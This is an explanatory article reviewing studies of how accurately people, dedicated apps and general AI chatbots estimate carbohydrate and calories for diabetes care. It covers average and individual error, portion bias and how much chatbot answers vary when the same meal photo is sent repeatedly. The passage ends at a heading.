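In Canada, 50 adults with type 1 diabetes made unaided estimates of the carbohydrate in 692 meals and snacks over about three days of ordinary eating. Roversi and colleagues, in *Modeling Carbohydrate Counting Error in Type 1 Diabetes Management*, compared these estimates with a dietitian's analysis of the participants' food diaries. The participants underestimated about 63% of the meals.

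| Carbohydrate in the meal | Average signed error | Standard deviation | Largest underestimate | Largest overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 20 g | +0.5 g | 4.8 g | 14 g | 17 g |
| 20–40 g | +0.8 g | 10.9 g | 24 g | 53 g |
| 40–60 g | −0.4 g | 12.0 g | 36 g | 70 g |
| 60–80 g | −7.0 g | 15.7 g | 56 g | 43 g |
| 80–100 g | −10.3 g | 21.3 g | 63 g | 56 g |
| Over 100 g | −29.4 g | 33.4 g | 142 g | 43 g |

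For meals with up to 60 g of carbohydrate, the average error is close to zero, but individual estimates can be far off. Based on the standard deviation, about 95% of estimates in the 40–60 g band fell between roughly 24 g too low and 23 g too high. Above 100 g, people underestimated by 29 g on average, which would make the insulin dose almost 3 units too small at a ratio of 10 g per unit.

Neither education nor years on insulin significantly predicted the error, so experience did not seem to help much. The best statistical model, based mainly on the type of meal and its carbohydrate content, explained 34.9% of the variation, leaving most of the error at any one meal unpredictable. Because the reference values came from diaries, people's true errors may have been larger than those in the table.

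### Apps that measure the portion

GoCARB, a photo system from Bern, is now mainly of historical interest, but its evaluation set the pattern for later comparisons. In *Carbohydrate Estimation by a Mobile Phone-Based System Versus Self-Estimations of Individuals* (Rhyner, Loher and colleagues, 2016), 19 adults with type 1 diabetes each estimated the carbohydrate in six weighed meals from a hospital restaurant, first unaided and then with the app. The app needed two photos and a reference card beside the plate. Mean absolute error was 27.9 g unaided and 12.3 g with GoCARB.

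One participant, who overestimated every meal and missed by 158 g on average, accounts for much of that gap. Without this person, the errors were 17.8 g unaided and 12.8 g with the app, still a significant difference. GoCARB could recognise only nine broad classes of food. It identified all three foods on the plate in 60% of cases, and users corrected its mistakes in the rest, so the result reflects the app and an attentive user together. The researchers included GoCARB's own developers and an employee of Roche Diabetes Care, a device company.

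Vasiloglou and colleagues later compared GoCARB with six dietitians on 54 of these restaurant dishes. GoCARB's mean absolute error was 14.8 g, nearly the same as the dietitians'.

Baumgartner, Kuhn and colleagues (2024), in *Carbohydrate Estimation Accuracy of Two Commercially Available Smartphone Applications*, had 53 people with type 1 diabetes estimate the carbohydrate in cooked hospital meals, again with weighed food as the reference. Each person judged two meals in three sizes, first unaided and then with SNAQ for one meal and Calorie Mama for the other. Both apps recognise the food, but SNAQ also measures the amount, while Calorie Mama starts from a standard portion that the user can adjust.

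The mean absolute error was 21 g for people, 24 g for Calorie Mama and 13.1 g for SNAQ. This suggests that identifying the food is easier than measuring the portion, and that a tool gains its advantage from measuring the portion. Baumgartner and colleagues write that SNAQ outperformed both alternatives, yet they give P values above 0.05, the usual cut-off for statistical significance. Either the greater-than sign is a misprint or chance could explain the difference. Craig reports from the same study that estimates were off by more than 10 g in 45% of cases when people worked alone and in 38% with SNAQ. The app seems to have reduced the size of the largest errors more than the number of meals with an error large enough to affect the dose.

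### A dedicated app against a general chatbot

NutriDish, made by the Singapore company Buzud, also measures portions. Users photograph the food from two angles beside an object of known size, such as a standard plate or a coin. Lian and colleagues, from hospitals and universities in Singapore, compared it with ChatGPT-5 in August 2025. They gave ChatGPT-5 the meal image and one sentence asking for the amount of carbohydrate. A dietitian calculated the reference values from the weighed food without knowing either tool's answer.

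NutriDish had a mean absolute error of 5.9 g, with 81% of its estimates within 10 g, and ChatGPT-5 had a mean absolute error of 8.7 g, with 69% within 10 g. The limits of agreement, roughly calculated from the published confidence intervals, run from about 15 g too low to 16 g too high for NutriDish and from about 19 g too low to 24 g too high for ChatGPT-5. For the adult in the earlier examples, whose glucose shifts by 0.25 mmol/L per gram, a 24 g overestimate lowers glucose by 6 mmol/L.

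The test foods were easier to estimate than what people in Singapore typically eat. The researchers left out soups, drinks and dishes mixed with sauce because their portions are hard to judge by sight, and the 150 items averaged only 35 g of carbohydrate. On composite meals, 65% of NutriDish's estimates were within 10 g. The figure was 57% with a coin as the size reference, so the app's accuracy depends on which reference object the user chooses. Earlier general models had more trouble with mixed food. In a test of ChatGPT-4o cited by Lian and colleagues, only 43 to 47% of estimates for composite meals were within 10 g.

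NutriDish had a procedure for using the reference object, while the prompt to ChatGPT-5 didn't mention the object or give its size, so the comparison does not show that a dedicated model analyzes food images better than a general one. A user who writes "the plate is 26 cm across and the rice is cooked" might get a better answer from ChatGPT-5 than the researchers did.

### What happens when the user supplies the weights

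Tecce and colleagues (2025) tested how much such details help. According to Type1Better's *Can AI count your carbs?*, a summary for people with type 1 diabetes, they gave ChatGPT-4o and Gemini Advanced the same meals at three levels of detail. The reference values came from MetaDieta, a nutrition analysis program. Craig reports that there were fifty meals and gives the exact errors for the least and most detailed versions.

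| Information supplied | ChatGPT-4o, average error | Gemini Advanced, average error |
|---|---|---|
| Name and photo | 34.8% | 45% |
| Name, photo and some ingredients | 18% | 29% |
| Name, photo and all ingredients with weights | 13.7% | 13% |

A partial ingredient list roughly halved ChatGPT-4o's error. The list helped much more with packaged food, where the error fell to just under 8%, than with unpackaged food, where it was still 28%. These percentages don't show how much insulin a user would have missed or taken in excess, because they don't distinguish overestimates from underestimates and the error in grams depends on the meal. An 18% error is 4.5 g for a snack with 25 g of carbohydrate and 18 g for a plate of pasta with 100 g.

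When the user has weighed every ingredient, the model has little left to estimate visually. It looks up values and adds them. Craig points out that typing in the details takes about as long as entering the meal in a food database by hand.

The study by Zagaroli and colleagues, from a hospital in L'Aquila, Italy, tested only this last task. The team invented 124 meals rather than using photos or real food, and described each one with exact quantities, such as 80 g of wholewheat pasta with 10 g of olive oil. They gave the descriptions to four chatbots in late 2025. Two paediatric diabetologists and a nutritionist calculated the reference values from American and Italian food tables. The researchers report no funding or conflicts of interest.

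| Model | Bias | Mean absolute error | Limits of agreement | Off by more than 10 g, all meals | Off by more than 10 g, meals over 50 g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.0 | −0.3 g | 2.7 g | −7.8 to +7.2 g | 1.6% | 4.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −1.8 g | 4.8 g | −21.9 to +18.2 g | 8.9% | 29.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 | −1.1 g | 5.5 g | −22.1 to +19.9 g | 10.5% | 29.2% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | −2.6 g | 6.0 g | −25.2 to +20.1 g | 11.3% | 45.8% |

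In the main test, a model passed if its average error was within 5% of the average reference value (1.7 g). Only ChatGPT did, though Gemini and DeepSeek also passed when the margin was widened to 10% (3.4 g). A model with a small average error can still make large errors on individual meals. DeepSeek passed at the 10% margin but was off by more than 10 g on 7 of the 24 largest meals. Claude's average error on those 24 meals was 18.5 g, even though it had been given the weight of every ingredient.

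Zagaroli and colleagues suggest that the models' slight tendency to underestimate carbohydrate limits the theoretical risk of hypoglycaemia. However, the upper limits of agreement indicate that three of the four models could overestimate some meals by nearly 20 g. The researchers also conclude that the models' precision is comparable to that of clinicians' estimates, but they used those estimates as the reference and did not measure how precise they were.

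Newer models have since replaced all four, so the ranking is little help in choosing a chatbot today. Both this study and the one in Singapore scored only one answer per meal and therefore didn't measure how much answers vary when the same question is repeated.

A real user would rarely write such a clear description. "80 g of pasta" means roughly 55 g of carbohydrate if the pasta was weighed dry and roughly 24 g if it was weighed cooked. The prompt used in L'Aquila instructed the models to assume raw weights unless the description said otherwise, so someone who weighs cooked pasta without saying it is cooked could get a carbohydrate estimate about 30 g too high.

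### Large meals read low, small meals read high

People and AI models tend to make errors in the same direction. In the Canadian data, estimates were slightly high for small meals and well below the reference for large ones. Lian and colleagues report the same pattern, though slight, for NutriDish, and a similar one for ChatGPT-5 that fell just short of statistical significance. In L'Aquila, all four chatbots' answers varied less than the reference values.

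ChatGPT-4 adjusted too little for portion size when O'Hara and colleagues tested it on photographs of 38 meals, each shown in small, medium and large weighed portions. The meals weighed an average of 408, 581 and 798 g, while ChatGPT-4's estimates were 431, 426 and 530 g. From the small to the large portions, the actual weight nearly doubled, but the estimate rose by less than a quarter. Defaulting to a typical serving when the amount is hard to judge would produce this pattern. ChatGPT-4's carbohydrate estimates were less affected than its weight estimates and were 6.5% too low across all portion sizes.

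Some of the pattern in people's estimates may be a statistical artefact. If a dietitian's figure for a meal happens to be too high, the meal looks larger than it was and the person's estimate looks too low. Such errors can't explain the result for the weighed portions.

When a person and an app tend to err in the same direction, the person is less likely to catch the app's mistakes. Suppose a restaurant pasta contains 120 g of carbohydrate, the diner estimates 95 g, and the app estimates 90 g. Both estimates seem right because they are close, but at a ratio of 10 g per unit of insulin, the diner's would leave the dose 2.5 units short and the app's 3 units short. With snacks, the risk is too much insulin. If a parent and an app both estimate 18 g of carbohydrate in fruit that contains 12 g, the extra insulin would lower glucose by about 1.9 mmol/L in the small child from the earlier examples.

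### "People are worse, so the AI is safer"

The evidence only partly supports several premises needed to argue from figures like these that, because people estimate carbohydrate badly, a tool with a smaller average error must make dosing safer. *Humans vs. AI in Carb Counting*, a poster by Mazzoldi, Mazzoldi and Mazzoldi based on entries in the Carbsnap app, presents AI as a "scalable, consistent alternative".

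A fair comparison requires the person and the tool to estimate the same meals. They did so in the Bern studies of GoCARB, SNAQ and Calorie Mama, but in the L'Aquila and Singapore studies nobody with diabetes made estimates. Comparing the tools' errors in those two studies with human errors from elsewhere is misleading, because the Singapore items averaged 35 g of carbohydrate while lunches and dinners in the Canadian study averaged about 80 g. The gap between tool and human errors narrows at similar meal sizes. ChatGPT-5's errors had a standard deviation of about 11 g, the same as people's errors on meals of 20 to 40 g, and NutriDish's had one of about 8 g. This comparison is rough because the foods and reference methods differed, but it gives no sign that a general chatbot with a photo estimates an ordinary small meal more accurately than a person.

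Whether AI appears more accurate than people can also depend on which human estimates it is compared with. *App-based automated meal analysis in adults with type 1 diabetes* (Piazza, Laesser and colleagues, 2025) cites average human errors from 20.9% to 71.0% in different studies. ChatGPT-4o's error of 34.8% from a name and a photo falls within that range.

Comparing chatbots with people's own estimates also assumes that both have the same information. People eating at home often know things a camera can't record, such as that the cola is diet, that the sauce came from a jar with a label, or how their glucose responded to the same dish last week. A participant looking at an unfamiliar hospital meal has few of these advantages. In L'Aquila, the chatbots had the extra information, because the descriptions stated the weights. A fair comparison there would be with a person who had the same list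 and a food table. That person could work out the answer, so the chatbot would mainly save time.

Comparing people's estimates with a tool's also has to account for the direction of the errors, which differs. In the GoCARB study, people underestimated 60.5% of the meals, while the app's errors were split almost evenly between too high and too low. ChatGPT-5 overestimated the Singapore items by 2.8 g on average. Someone who tends to estimate low and switches to one of these tools could have a smaller average error but overestimate more meals, and overestimating is more urgently dangerous than underestimating.

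Even a perfect carbohydrate estimate can produce too large an insulin dose if a clinician has set the person's insulin-to-carbohydrate ratio to make up for their habitually low estimates. That person would need a new ratio before the more accurate estimate became safer.

People also make extreme errors, which gives some support to the argument for AI tools. One Canadian estimate was 142 g too low, and one participant in the GoCARB study greatly overestimated every meal. But a tool isn't necessarily more consistent. The standard deviation of Calorie Mama's absolute errors was 36.5 g, compared with 21.5 g for its intended users.

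Finally, the argument holds only if the user would otherwise have guessed unaided. Piazza and colleagues asked 42 adults on automated insulin delivery how they usually managed meals. Experience was the most common answer (91%), but 62% used food labels and 48% weighed food. For someone who stops weighing food because a photo is quicker, the app should be compared with the scale, which will usually be more accurate.

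In a randomised trial by the same researchers, time in range rose by 3.9 percentage points over three weeks in the group using SNAQ and fell by 2.4 points in the control group. After adjustment for starting values, the difference was 6.6 points in SNAQ's favour. Two European diabetes non-profits and the Diabetes Center Berne funded the study, and SNAQ's maker supplied the app but had no part in the research.

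In the SNAQ trial, participants followed the app's carbohydrate suggestion in only 19.2% of cases and entered a lower figure in 47.2%. Neither how far they departed from the suggestion nor in which direction significantly affected glucose after the meal. Piazza and colleagues think the app may have helped by making people pay more attention to the meal and the bolus. If they are right, the trial supports photographing the meal and thinking about it, but provides little evidence on whether the app's estimate is better than the user's.

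The argument is strongest for people who estimate their carbohydrates badly. In the GoCARB study, leaving out one such participant cut the app's average advantage from 15.6 g to 5.1 g. A tool that is off by 13 g could help someone who is usually off by 25 g a lot, but it would be of little use to someone who is usually within 8 g of the true value. People can check their own accuracy by estimating the carbohydrates in each meal before weighing the food, for a week or two.

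## Calorie estimates: small average error, large error for one person

The bolus formula doesn't use calorie estimates. People with diabetes use them mainly to lose weight, follow a meal plan or check that they are eating enough. In these cases, an error usually takes weeks to do harm.

### What the estimates are for

For people with overweight or obesity, *Facilitating Positive Health Behaviors and Well-being to Improve Health Outcomes* recommends an eating plan that supplies less energy than the body uses. Many people with type 2 diabetes need to lose at least 5% of their weight before glucose, blood lipids and blood pressure improve. In trials of obesity drugs, the plan typically supplies 500 kcal a day less than the person needs, according to the guideline *Pharmacologic treatment of obesity in adults* (2026). Participants who follow the plan and take a placebo usually lose only 2.6%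 of their weight.

If an app undercounts intake by 200 kcal a day, a planned deficit of 500 kcal is really 300 kcal. By the rough rule that a kilogram of body fat stores 7,700 kcal, the person would lose 2.7 kg in ten weeks instead of 4.5 kg. Body weight provides a check that doesn't depend on the app. If someone's weight hasn't changed after a month of logged deficits, either the log or the target is wrong.

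Some meal plans leave less room for error. The 5:2 pattern allows 500 to 600 kcal on two days a week, so an error of 150 kcal is at least a quarter of that day's allowance.

In type 2 diabetes, the effect of more accurate food estimates on glucose is uncertain. *Effects of basic carbohydrate counting versus standard dietary care for glycaemic control* (Ewers, Blond and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in which one group was taught to estimate carbohydrate. The group's estimates became much more accurate, but after six months its HbA1c had fallen by 0.5 percentage points, compared with 0.3 under standard care, a difference that could be due to chance. The pandemic stopped the trial at 48 of 226 planned participants, so it could have missed a real benefit.

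Drugs that mimic the gut hormone GLP-1, such as semaglutide, lower glucose and suppress appetite. People who take them eat 16 to 39% fewer calories, a range that *Macronutrient, Micronutrient Supplementation and Monitoring for Patients on GLP-1 Agonists* attributes to several small studies. Someone who used to eat 2,000 kcal a day would then eat 1,220 to 1,680 kcal. *Avoiding Malnutrition in the Era of Glucagon-Like Peptide-1 Medications* notes that people who take the drugs without proper guidance risk getting too little protein. For them, the harmful error is an overestimate, because it makes a poor diet look adequate, whereas for someone trying to lose weight it is an underestimate.

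Even an exact calorie figure can harm some people. The American Diabetes Association warns in its chapter that strict food tracking can be contraindicated for people at increased risk of disordered eating.

### When the harm comes within hours

Calorie errors can cause harm sooner when a person takes medication that lowers glucose whether or not they eat. Sulfonylureas, a class of tablets for type 2 diabetes, make the pancreas release more insulin. Coupler LLC's *GLIMEPIRIDE tablets, for oral use* (2024), the US prescribing information for one sulfonylurea, lists too little food, prolonged exercise and alcohol among the factors that make hypoglycaemia more likely, but gives no calorie threshold for the risk. Someone who takes the tablet at breakfast and aims for a 500 kcal lunch could eat only a 250 kcal salad because the app estimates it at 500, and have hypoglycaemia that afternoon.

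Fixed insulin doses create a similar risk. Suppose an app overestimates a rice dish by 100 kcal and the user leaves 100 kcal of rice uneaten to stay within the plan. The fixed dose still covers the roughly 20 g of carbohydrate in that rice. For the adult in the earlier examples, whose glucose shifts by 0.25 mmol/L per gram of carbohydrate, glucose would be 5 mmol/L lower than usual. The Association's chapter therefore recommends medical monitoring for anyone who fasts while taking insulin or drugs that stimulate its release.

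### Two errors that average to zero

Suppose two people with type 2 diabetes each have a target of 1,800 kcal a day. One takes a GLP-1 drug and eats 1,500 kcal, while the other eats 2,100 kcal. An app reports 1,800 kcal for both. Its errors are +300 and −300 kcal, so its average error is zero. But the first person is eating too little without knowing it, and the second has lost more than half of a planned 500 kcal deficit.

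A small average error is useful to a researcher studying what a whole population eats, but someone keeping a food diary needs to know the individual error, which the limits of agreement describe.

### Eight models and 802 weighed meals

*Small Average Error, Wide Individual Error*, Xiaomeng Li's October 2026 study of eight general AI models, measured both kinds of error. Link Heart, a nutrition software company that Li co-founded, paid for the work.

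The photographs came from an earlier feeding trial in Perth, Australia, described in *Accuracy of energy and nutrient intake estimation versus observed intake*. Researchers gave 152 adults breakfast, lunch and dinner from a single research kitchen and weighed the food before and after each meal. Participants followed study instructions and photographed their food on a tray beside a reference card, so a snapshot in a dim restaurant may give larger errors. They were university staff and students with an average age of 32. *The association of cognitive task scores with energy intake measurement error* reports that recruiters excluded people with serious medical conditions and anyone dieting to lose weight. The participants therefore had little in common with people who would use a calorie app for diabetes care.

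After cleaning the data, Li had 802 meals, with a median of 622 kcal eaten. On 148 days, from 101 people, all three meals were usable, and the median for a day was 2,017 kcal. Each model estimated what people ate in three ways:

1. From the photo taken before the meal, on the assumption that the person ate everything.
2. From the before and after photos in separate requests, with the second estimate subtracted from the first.
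3. From both photos in one request.

Subtracting the estimate for the leftovers from the estimate for the full tray led six of the eight models to underestimate intake by 8 to 34%, because they still estimated hundreds of kilocalories for a nearly empty tray. If a model estimates 700 kcal for the full tray and 280 kcal for the nearly empty one, the calculated intake is 420 kcal, even though the person ate almost everything.

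With the before and after photos in one request, the average error at a meal was 17 to 25% of the mean energy eaten, compared with 22 to 30% from the before photo alone. For several models, Li achieved much of this improvement by multiplying the before-photo estimate by about 0.87, the average share that other participants ate. Compared with that adjusted estimate, adding the after photo reduced the error by a further 2.2 to 4.4 percentage points, mainly in meals with food left over.

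The table shows each model's errors over a whole day when it saw both photos. Minus signs mean underestimates.

| Model | Energy, average error | Energy, limits of agreement | Days within 191 kcal | Carbohydrate, average error | Carbohydrate, limits of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | −12.0% | −53% to +29% | 29% | +1% | −40% to +43% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −0.6% | −41% to +40% | 41% | +14% | −33% to +62% |
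| Claude Opus 5.5 | +12.0% | −25% to +49% | 43% | +25% | −24% to +75% |
| GPT-6 luna | −4.3% | −38% to +30% | 43% | +12% | −31% to +55% |
| GPT-6.1 sol | +3.4% | −31% to +38% | 51% | +16% | −26% to +58% |
| GPT-6 astra | +7.6% | −27% to +42% | 45% | +21% | −23% to +64% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −0.5% | −28% to +27% | 57% | +11% | −25% to +47% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | +4.5% | −25% to +34% | 55% | +11% | −29% to +51% |

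Before running the two-photo tests, Li set two criteria for energy estimates. The average daily error had to be within ±10%, and the limits of agreement within ±30%. Five models had a 90% confidence interval for the average error that was entirely within ±10%: Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6 luna, GPT-6.1 sol and both Gemini models. GPT-6 astra narrowly missed because its interval reached 10.3%.

Only Gemini 3.8 Flash met the second limit, and so narrowly that its true limits could lie outside 30%. On a day of 2,017 kcal, its estimate could be about 565 kcal too low or 545 kcal too high. Either error is larger than the 500 kcal deficit in a typical weight-loss plan. Sonnet 5.5 had almost the same average error, but its estimates could be off by more than 800 kcal in either direction.

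Li chose these thresholds for the study, and they are not clinical standards. The 30% limit is close to what trained analysts achieved from participants' photos in the same feeding trial. People who reported their own intake the next day in an online questionnaire were much less accurate, with errors of very roughly −52% to +62%. Li gives these figures only as a rough guide, because they come from different feeding days. They suggest that a photo estimate may be no worse than the diary it replaces, but both are too imprecise to confirm a 500 kcal deficit on a single day.

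Averaging over a week removes only part of the error, because some of it recurs in the same person. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, differences between people accounted for about 37% of the variation in daily errors. At that rate, one person's seven-day average could still be off by about 18%, or 360 kcal a day. This estimate is rough because more than half the participants had only one complete day and Li did not test weekly averages. A recurring error does less harm to someone who only compares this week with last week.

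Calibration mostly corrects the average error. Li adjusted each model's estimates using 20 meals eaten by other participants. Opus 5.5's average daily error fell from +12.1% to +0.5%, but the span between its limits of agreement shrank only from 74 to 67 percentage points. For GPT-6.1 sol, the share of days with an error within 191 kcal dropped from 51% to 41% after calibration. Repeating a request changed a model's average error by at most 1.4 percentage points, and longer reasoning clearly helped only the smallest Claude model.

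### How uneaten food hides an underestimated portion

If a tray holds 800 kcal and the person leaves 100 kcal, they have eaten 700 kcal. A model that sees only the photo taken before the meal and correctly estimates 800 kcal will appear to be 100 kcal too high when compared with what the person ate. An estimate of 700 kcal will appear correct, even though it underestimates the food on the tray.

In the feeding trial, participants left an average of 103 kcal per meal. From the photo taken before the meal, Sonnet 5.5 underestimated the food on the tray by an average of 104 kcal, so its average estimate was only 1 kcal below what participants ate. GPT-6 astra overestimated the food on the tray by only 4 kcal on average, and so overestimated intake by 107 kcal.

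Sonnet's apparent accuracy depends on how much food people leave uneaten. If someone finishes all three meals, the same underestimate makes the day's total about 310 kcal too low. If someone on a GLP-1 drug eats half of a 700 kcal dinner, an estimate of about 600 kcal from a photo taken before the meal is 250 kcal too high. A study that reports only the average error from one photo would not show either problem.

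### Small eaters look like average eaters

All eight models overestimated low-intake days relative to high-intake days. When true intake doubled, their estimates rose by only about 67 to 82%. Li interprets this as the estimates being pulled toward a typical meal. O'Hara and colleagues saw a similar pattern when ChatGPT-4 judged small and large portions.

For example, a model in the middle of that range that is exactly right at 2,000 kcal a day would report about 1,330 kcal for someone who eats 1,200, and about 2,770 kcal for someone who eats 3,000. It would overestimate intake for the person with little appetite and underestimate it for the person with a large appetite, and both errors are in the harmful direction for the people most likely to be tracking calories.

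Protein errors can instead make an adequate intake look too low. Every model underestimated daily protein, by 3 to 29% on average, and the error was larger in protein-rich meals. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the most accurate model for energy, underestimated protein by 20%. *Lean Mass and Musculoskeletal Preservation in GLP-1-Based Obesity Treatment* cites a study in which only 43% of people on GLP-1 drugs ate at least 1.2 g of protein per kilogram of body weight a day. An 80 kg person who eats 100 g a day meets that target of 96 g, but an estimate 20% too low would show 80 g.

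### Why the carbohydrate results don't give a dosing error

Seven of the eight models overestimated daily carbohydrate, by 11 to 25% on average, and the eighth, Haiku 5.5, was close to the true amount. For someone who eats 200 g of carbohydrate a day and takes 1 unit of insulin per 10 g, these overestimates would add 2.2 to 5 units of insulin over the day.

Some of that surplus may come from different definitions of carbohydrate. The dietitians who assigned the reference values used the Australian AUSNUT food tables, according to *Comprehensive Evaluation of Large Multimodal Models for Nutrition Analysis* (2025). Those tables exclude fibre from carbohydrate, whereas American food labels include it. Li's prompt didn't specify which definition to use. If a model used the American one, 25 g of fibre on a day with 220 g of carbohydrate would by itself produce an 11% overestimate.

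A daily percentage error also doesn't show how wrong any one bolus would be. On a day with 200 g of carbohydrate, a 15% overestimate is 30 g. For someone who takes 1 unit of insulin per 10 g, that could mean 10 g too much at each of three meals, adding 1 unit each time. Or the estimate could be right at breakfast, 15 g too low at lunch and 45 g too high at dinner, adding 4.5 units shortly before bed. Li reports carbohydrate errors only for whole days, so the results don't distinguish between these cases. The estimates also relied on a photo taken after the meal, which isn't available when a person takes a bolus before eating.

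## Repeatability: one meal, different answers

Repeatability is how closely a model's answers agree when it receives the same photo and question more than once. The spread of those answers is called within-photo variability. People who photograph a meal for an app usually ask only once, so if the model would have returned a different number a minute later, the insulin dose depends partly on chance. A model can do well on repeatability and badly on accuracy, or the reverse.

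Diabettech's *I Asked AI to Count My Carbs 27,000 Times*, Tim Street's account of a preprint he published in April 2026, has an example of each failure. Street sent one photo of a paella to Gemini 2.5 Pro more than 500 times, and the answers ranged from 55 g to 484 g of carbohydrate. Nobody had established how much the paella contained, but those two answers can't both be close. Claude Sonnet 4.6 put a cheese sandwich at about 28 g in all 510 requests, although it contained 40 g, from two slices of bread labelled 20 g each. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview also settled near 28 g.

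The adult in the earlier examples takes 1 unit of insulin per 10 g of carbohydrate, so the paella estimates correspond to doses from 5.5 to 48.4 units. The sandwich estimate gives 2.8 units instead of 4 every time. If an app underestimated every food to the same degree, a clinician could correct for it by adjusting the insulin-to-carbohydrate ratio. That would not work here because all four models in the study overestimated carbohydrate on average, so a ratio that corrected the sandwich dose would make the typical overestimate more dangerous.

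### Why the answer changes

A language model writes its reply piece by piece, choosing each piece from several possible continuations according to their probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often it chooses an unlikely one. Street set it to 0.01, close to the minimum, at which a model should nearly always choose the most probable continuation. Some randomness still remains, partly because tiny rounding differences on the provider's servers can change the choice between continuations with nearly equal probabilities. An early choice affects the rest of the reply. If one reply treats a pan of paella as a single serving and another divides it into four, the carbohydrate figures could differ fourfold even if both replies estimate the same amount of rice in the pan.

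### Thirteen photos and 26,904 requests

Street used 13 phone photos of real meals and four models. According to the preprint's methods, as quoted by the forum user YeGoblynQueenne, Street sent each photo to each model between 495 and 561 times, for 26,904 requests in total. Every request used the same prompt, which Street had adapted from iAPS, an open-source automated insulin delivery system, so it resembled what a real app sends.

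The table gives the spread for each model. The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation of the answers divided by their mean. The last two columns give the difference between the lowest and highest answers for one photo, converted from Street's insulin units at 10 g per unit.

| Model | Median coefficient of variation | Lowest to highest, median photo | Lowest to highest, worst photo |
|---|---|---|---|
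| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.4% | 9 g | 136 g |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.4% | 23 g | 166 g |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 10.3% | 29 g | 162 g |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.0% | 47 g | 429 g |

For a meal that a model estimates at 60 g on average, a coefficient of variation of 2.4% means a standard deviation of 1.4 g, and 11% means 6.6 g. The standard deviation is closer to what a person faces when asking once than the range between the lowest and highest answers, which can only grow with more requests. The 429 g for the paella is the range across more than 500 answers. It would lead to an overdose of 42.9 units only if the plate held 55 g and the person received the highest answer. Still, even the most consistent model gave answers 136 g apart for one photo.

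### How many answers would have moved a dose

Street converted carbohydrate errors into insulin doses at 10 g per unit, using the five photos with the best reference values. At this ratio, a dose error of more than 2 units means a carbohydrate error of more than 20 g, which would shift the example adult's glucose by over 5 mmol/L. Street treats a dose error above 5 units as a risk of severe hypoglycaemia.

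- No answer from Claude Sonnet 4.6 was off by more than 2 units.
- GPT-5.4 was off by more than 2 units in 37% of its answers.
- Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was off by more than 2 units in 12%.
- Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by more than 5 units in 12%. Its worst answer would have added 11.3 units for a meal of 34 g, which means it estimated about 147 g.

None of Claude's errors exceeded Street's 2-unit limit, but this is limited reassurance because that limit allows errors of up to 20 g. The personal limits calculated earlier for the same adult were about 7 to 11 g, depending on the glucose target. The 12 g error on the sandwich is within Street's limit but would leave that adult's glucose about 3 mmol/L too high.

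The percentages also come from very few meals. Nine of the 13 photos had a reference value. Street took two of these values from bread labels and three from weighed portions, and these five meals make up the strong set: the cheese sandwich, soup with bread, a Bakewell tart, a bakery cookie and a breakfast burrito. He judged the portion without weighing it for three others, and estimated everything by eye for a plate of churros. The four restaurant dishes, including the paella, had no reference value.

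Sending each photo 500 times measures the spread for that photo very well, but with only five meals, one can dominate the result. GPT-5.4 estimated the cheese sandwich at 74 g on average, 34 g too high. Since each photo supplied about a fifth of the answers, the sandwich alone could account for up to 20 of the 37 percentage points. It also accounts for more than half of GPT-5.4's average overestimate of 1.2 units per meal. Across the other four meals, the average would be roughly 0.65 units. A different choice of five meals might well have changed the order of the models.

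### "Nobody uses it like that"

One objection from Diabettech readers was that Street had withheld the context any real person would have. A commenter said that when they typed in the brand of chicken tenders and specified that the dressing contained no carbohydrate, they usually got a narrow range, such as 20 to 25 g. The reply under the article was that many people do send only a photo, and that the study's point was that a photo isn't enough.

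Street had already seen that context can help. In Diabettech's *In Conversation with…. Carb Counting with AI*, an informal test from July 2025, he asked six chatbots about a photo of a bakery cookie. Perplexity first estimated 7 to 22 g of carbohydrate for a standard cookie, and ChatGPT estimated 55 to 65 g for a large one. After he added that the cookie weighed 105 g, all six gave figures between 45 and 74 g. For a plate of salmon and potato salad with a drink beside it, ChatGPT estimated 60 to 65 g if the drink was juice and 30 to 35 g if it was unsweetened tea, a detail the person eating would know. Each chatbot's answer came from a single conversation, so the test shows that a weight brings different models' estimates closer together, but not that it makes one model's estimates more repeatable. Street's 2026 figures apply to photos sent without a description and may overstate the spread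 for someone who supplies weights and brands.

The other objection was that the study had no human comparison. One reader argued that nobody could call the models unsafe without people's estimates for the same photos, because those might be worse. Street answered that research had already shown people to be inaccurate, and that their estimates generally vary much less than the models' do. He added that users never see how much a model's answers vary and tend to trust the one figure they get.

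The reader is right that choosing between a chatbot and one's own judgement requires a comparison with people, but the finding that a single answer can be far from the model's average doesn't depend on one. Street's claim that people vary less is plausible, but his study didn't test it. The Canadian study of 692 meals can't test it either, because it recorded only one estimate per meal. A fair test would show people the same plates again a few weeks later, mixed in with others.

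The commenter with the chicken tenders also advised people not to enter 480 g into a pump if they have never eaten 480 g. This sensible advice would guard against the worst paella answer, but not against an answer of 75 g for a meal that the same model usually estimates at 60 g, because 75 g looks ordinary. That error would give this adult an extra 1.5 units of insulin.

### The wrong food, five hundred times

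Street found food-identification errors in eight of the 13 photos. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the Bakewell tart, a British almond tart, as a Linzer torte in all 510 requests. GPT-5.4 labelled it a jam tart or a cake bar, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got it right 99.8% of the time. Three of the models identified crema catalana as crème brûlée every time. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview ever named it correctly, in 3.4% of its answers.

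Many of these mistakes hardly matter for insulin dosing. Crema catalana and crème brûlée are both custards topped with burnt sugar, and portions of the same size contain similar amounts of carbohydrate. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview added non-existent deli meat to the cheese sandwich in 17.4% of its answers. Diabettech warns that this could inflate the carbohydrate estimate, but sliced meat contains almost no carbohydrate, so the error would distort a calorie count more than a bolus.

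Mistaking a low-carbohydrate food for one made with pastry is more serious. In the 2025 test, Claude took the salmon for a slice of quiche and estimated 37 to 60 g for the plate, while Grok estimated 20 to 30 g from the potato salad alone. At one unit of insulin per 10 g, the midpoints of those ranges differ by more than 2 units.

Asking several times can correct a mistake that appears in only some of the answers. The deli meat appeared in about one answer in six, so most of the answers in a few repeats would usually leave it out. The Linzer torte appeared in every answer, so repeating the question would not correct that mistake.

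### Camera angle or chance

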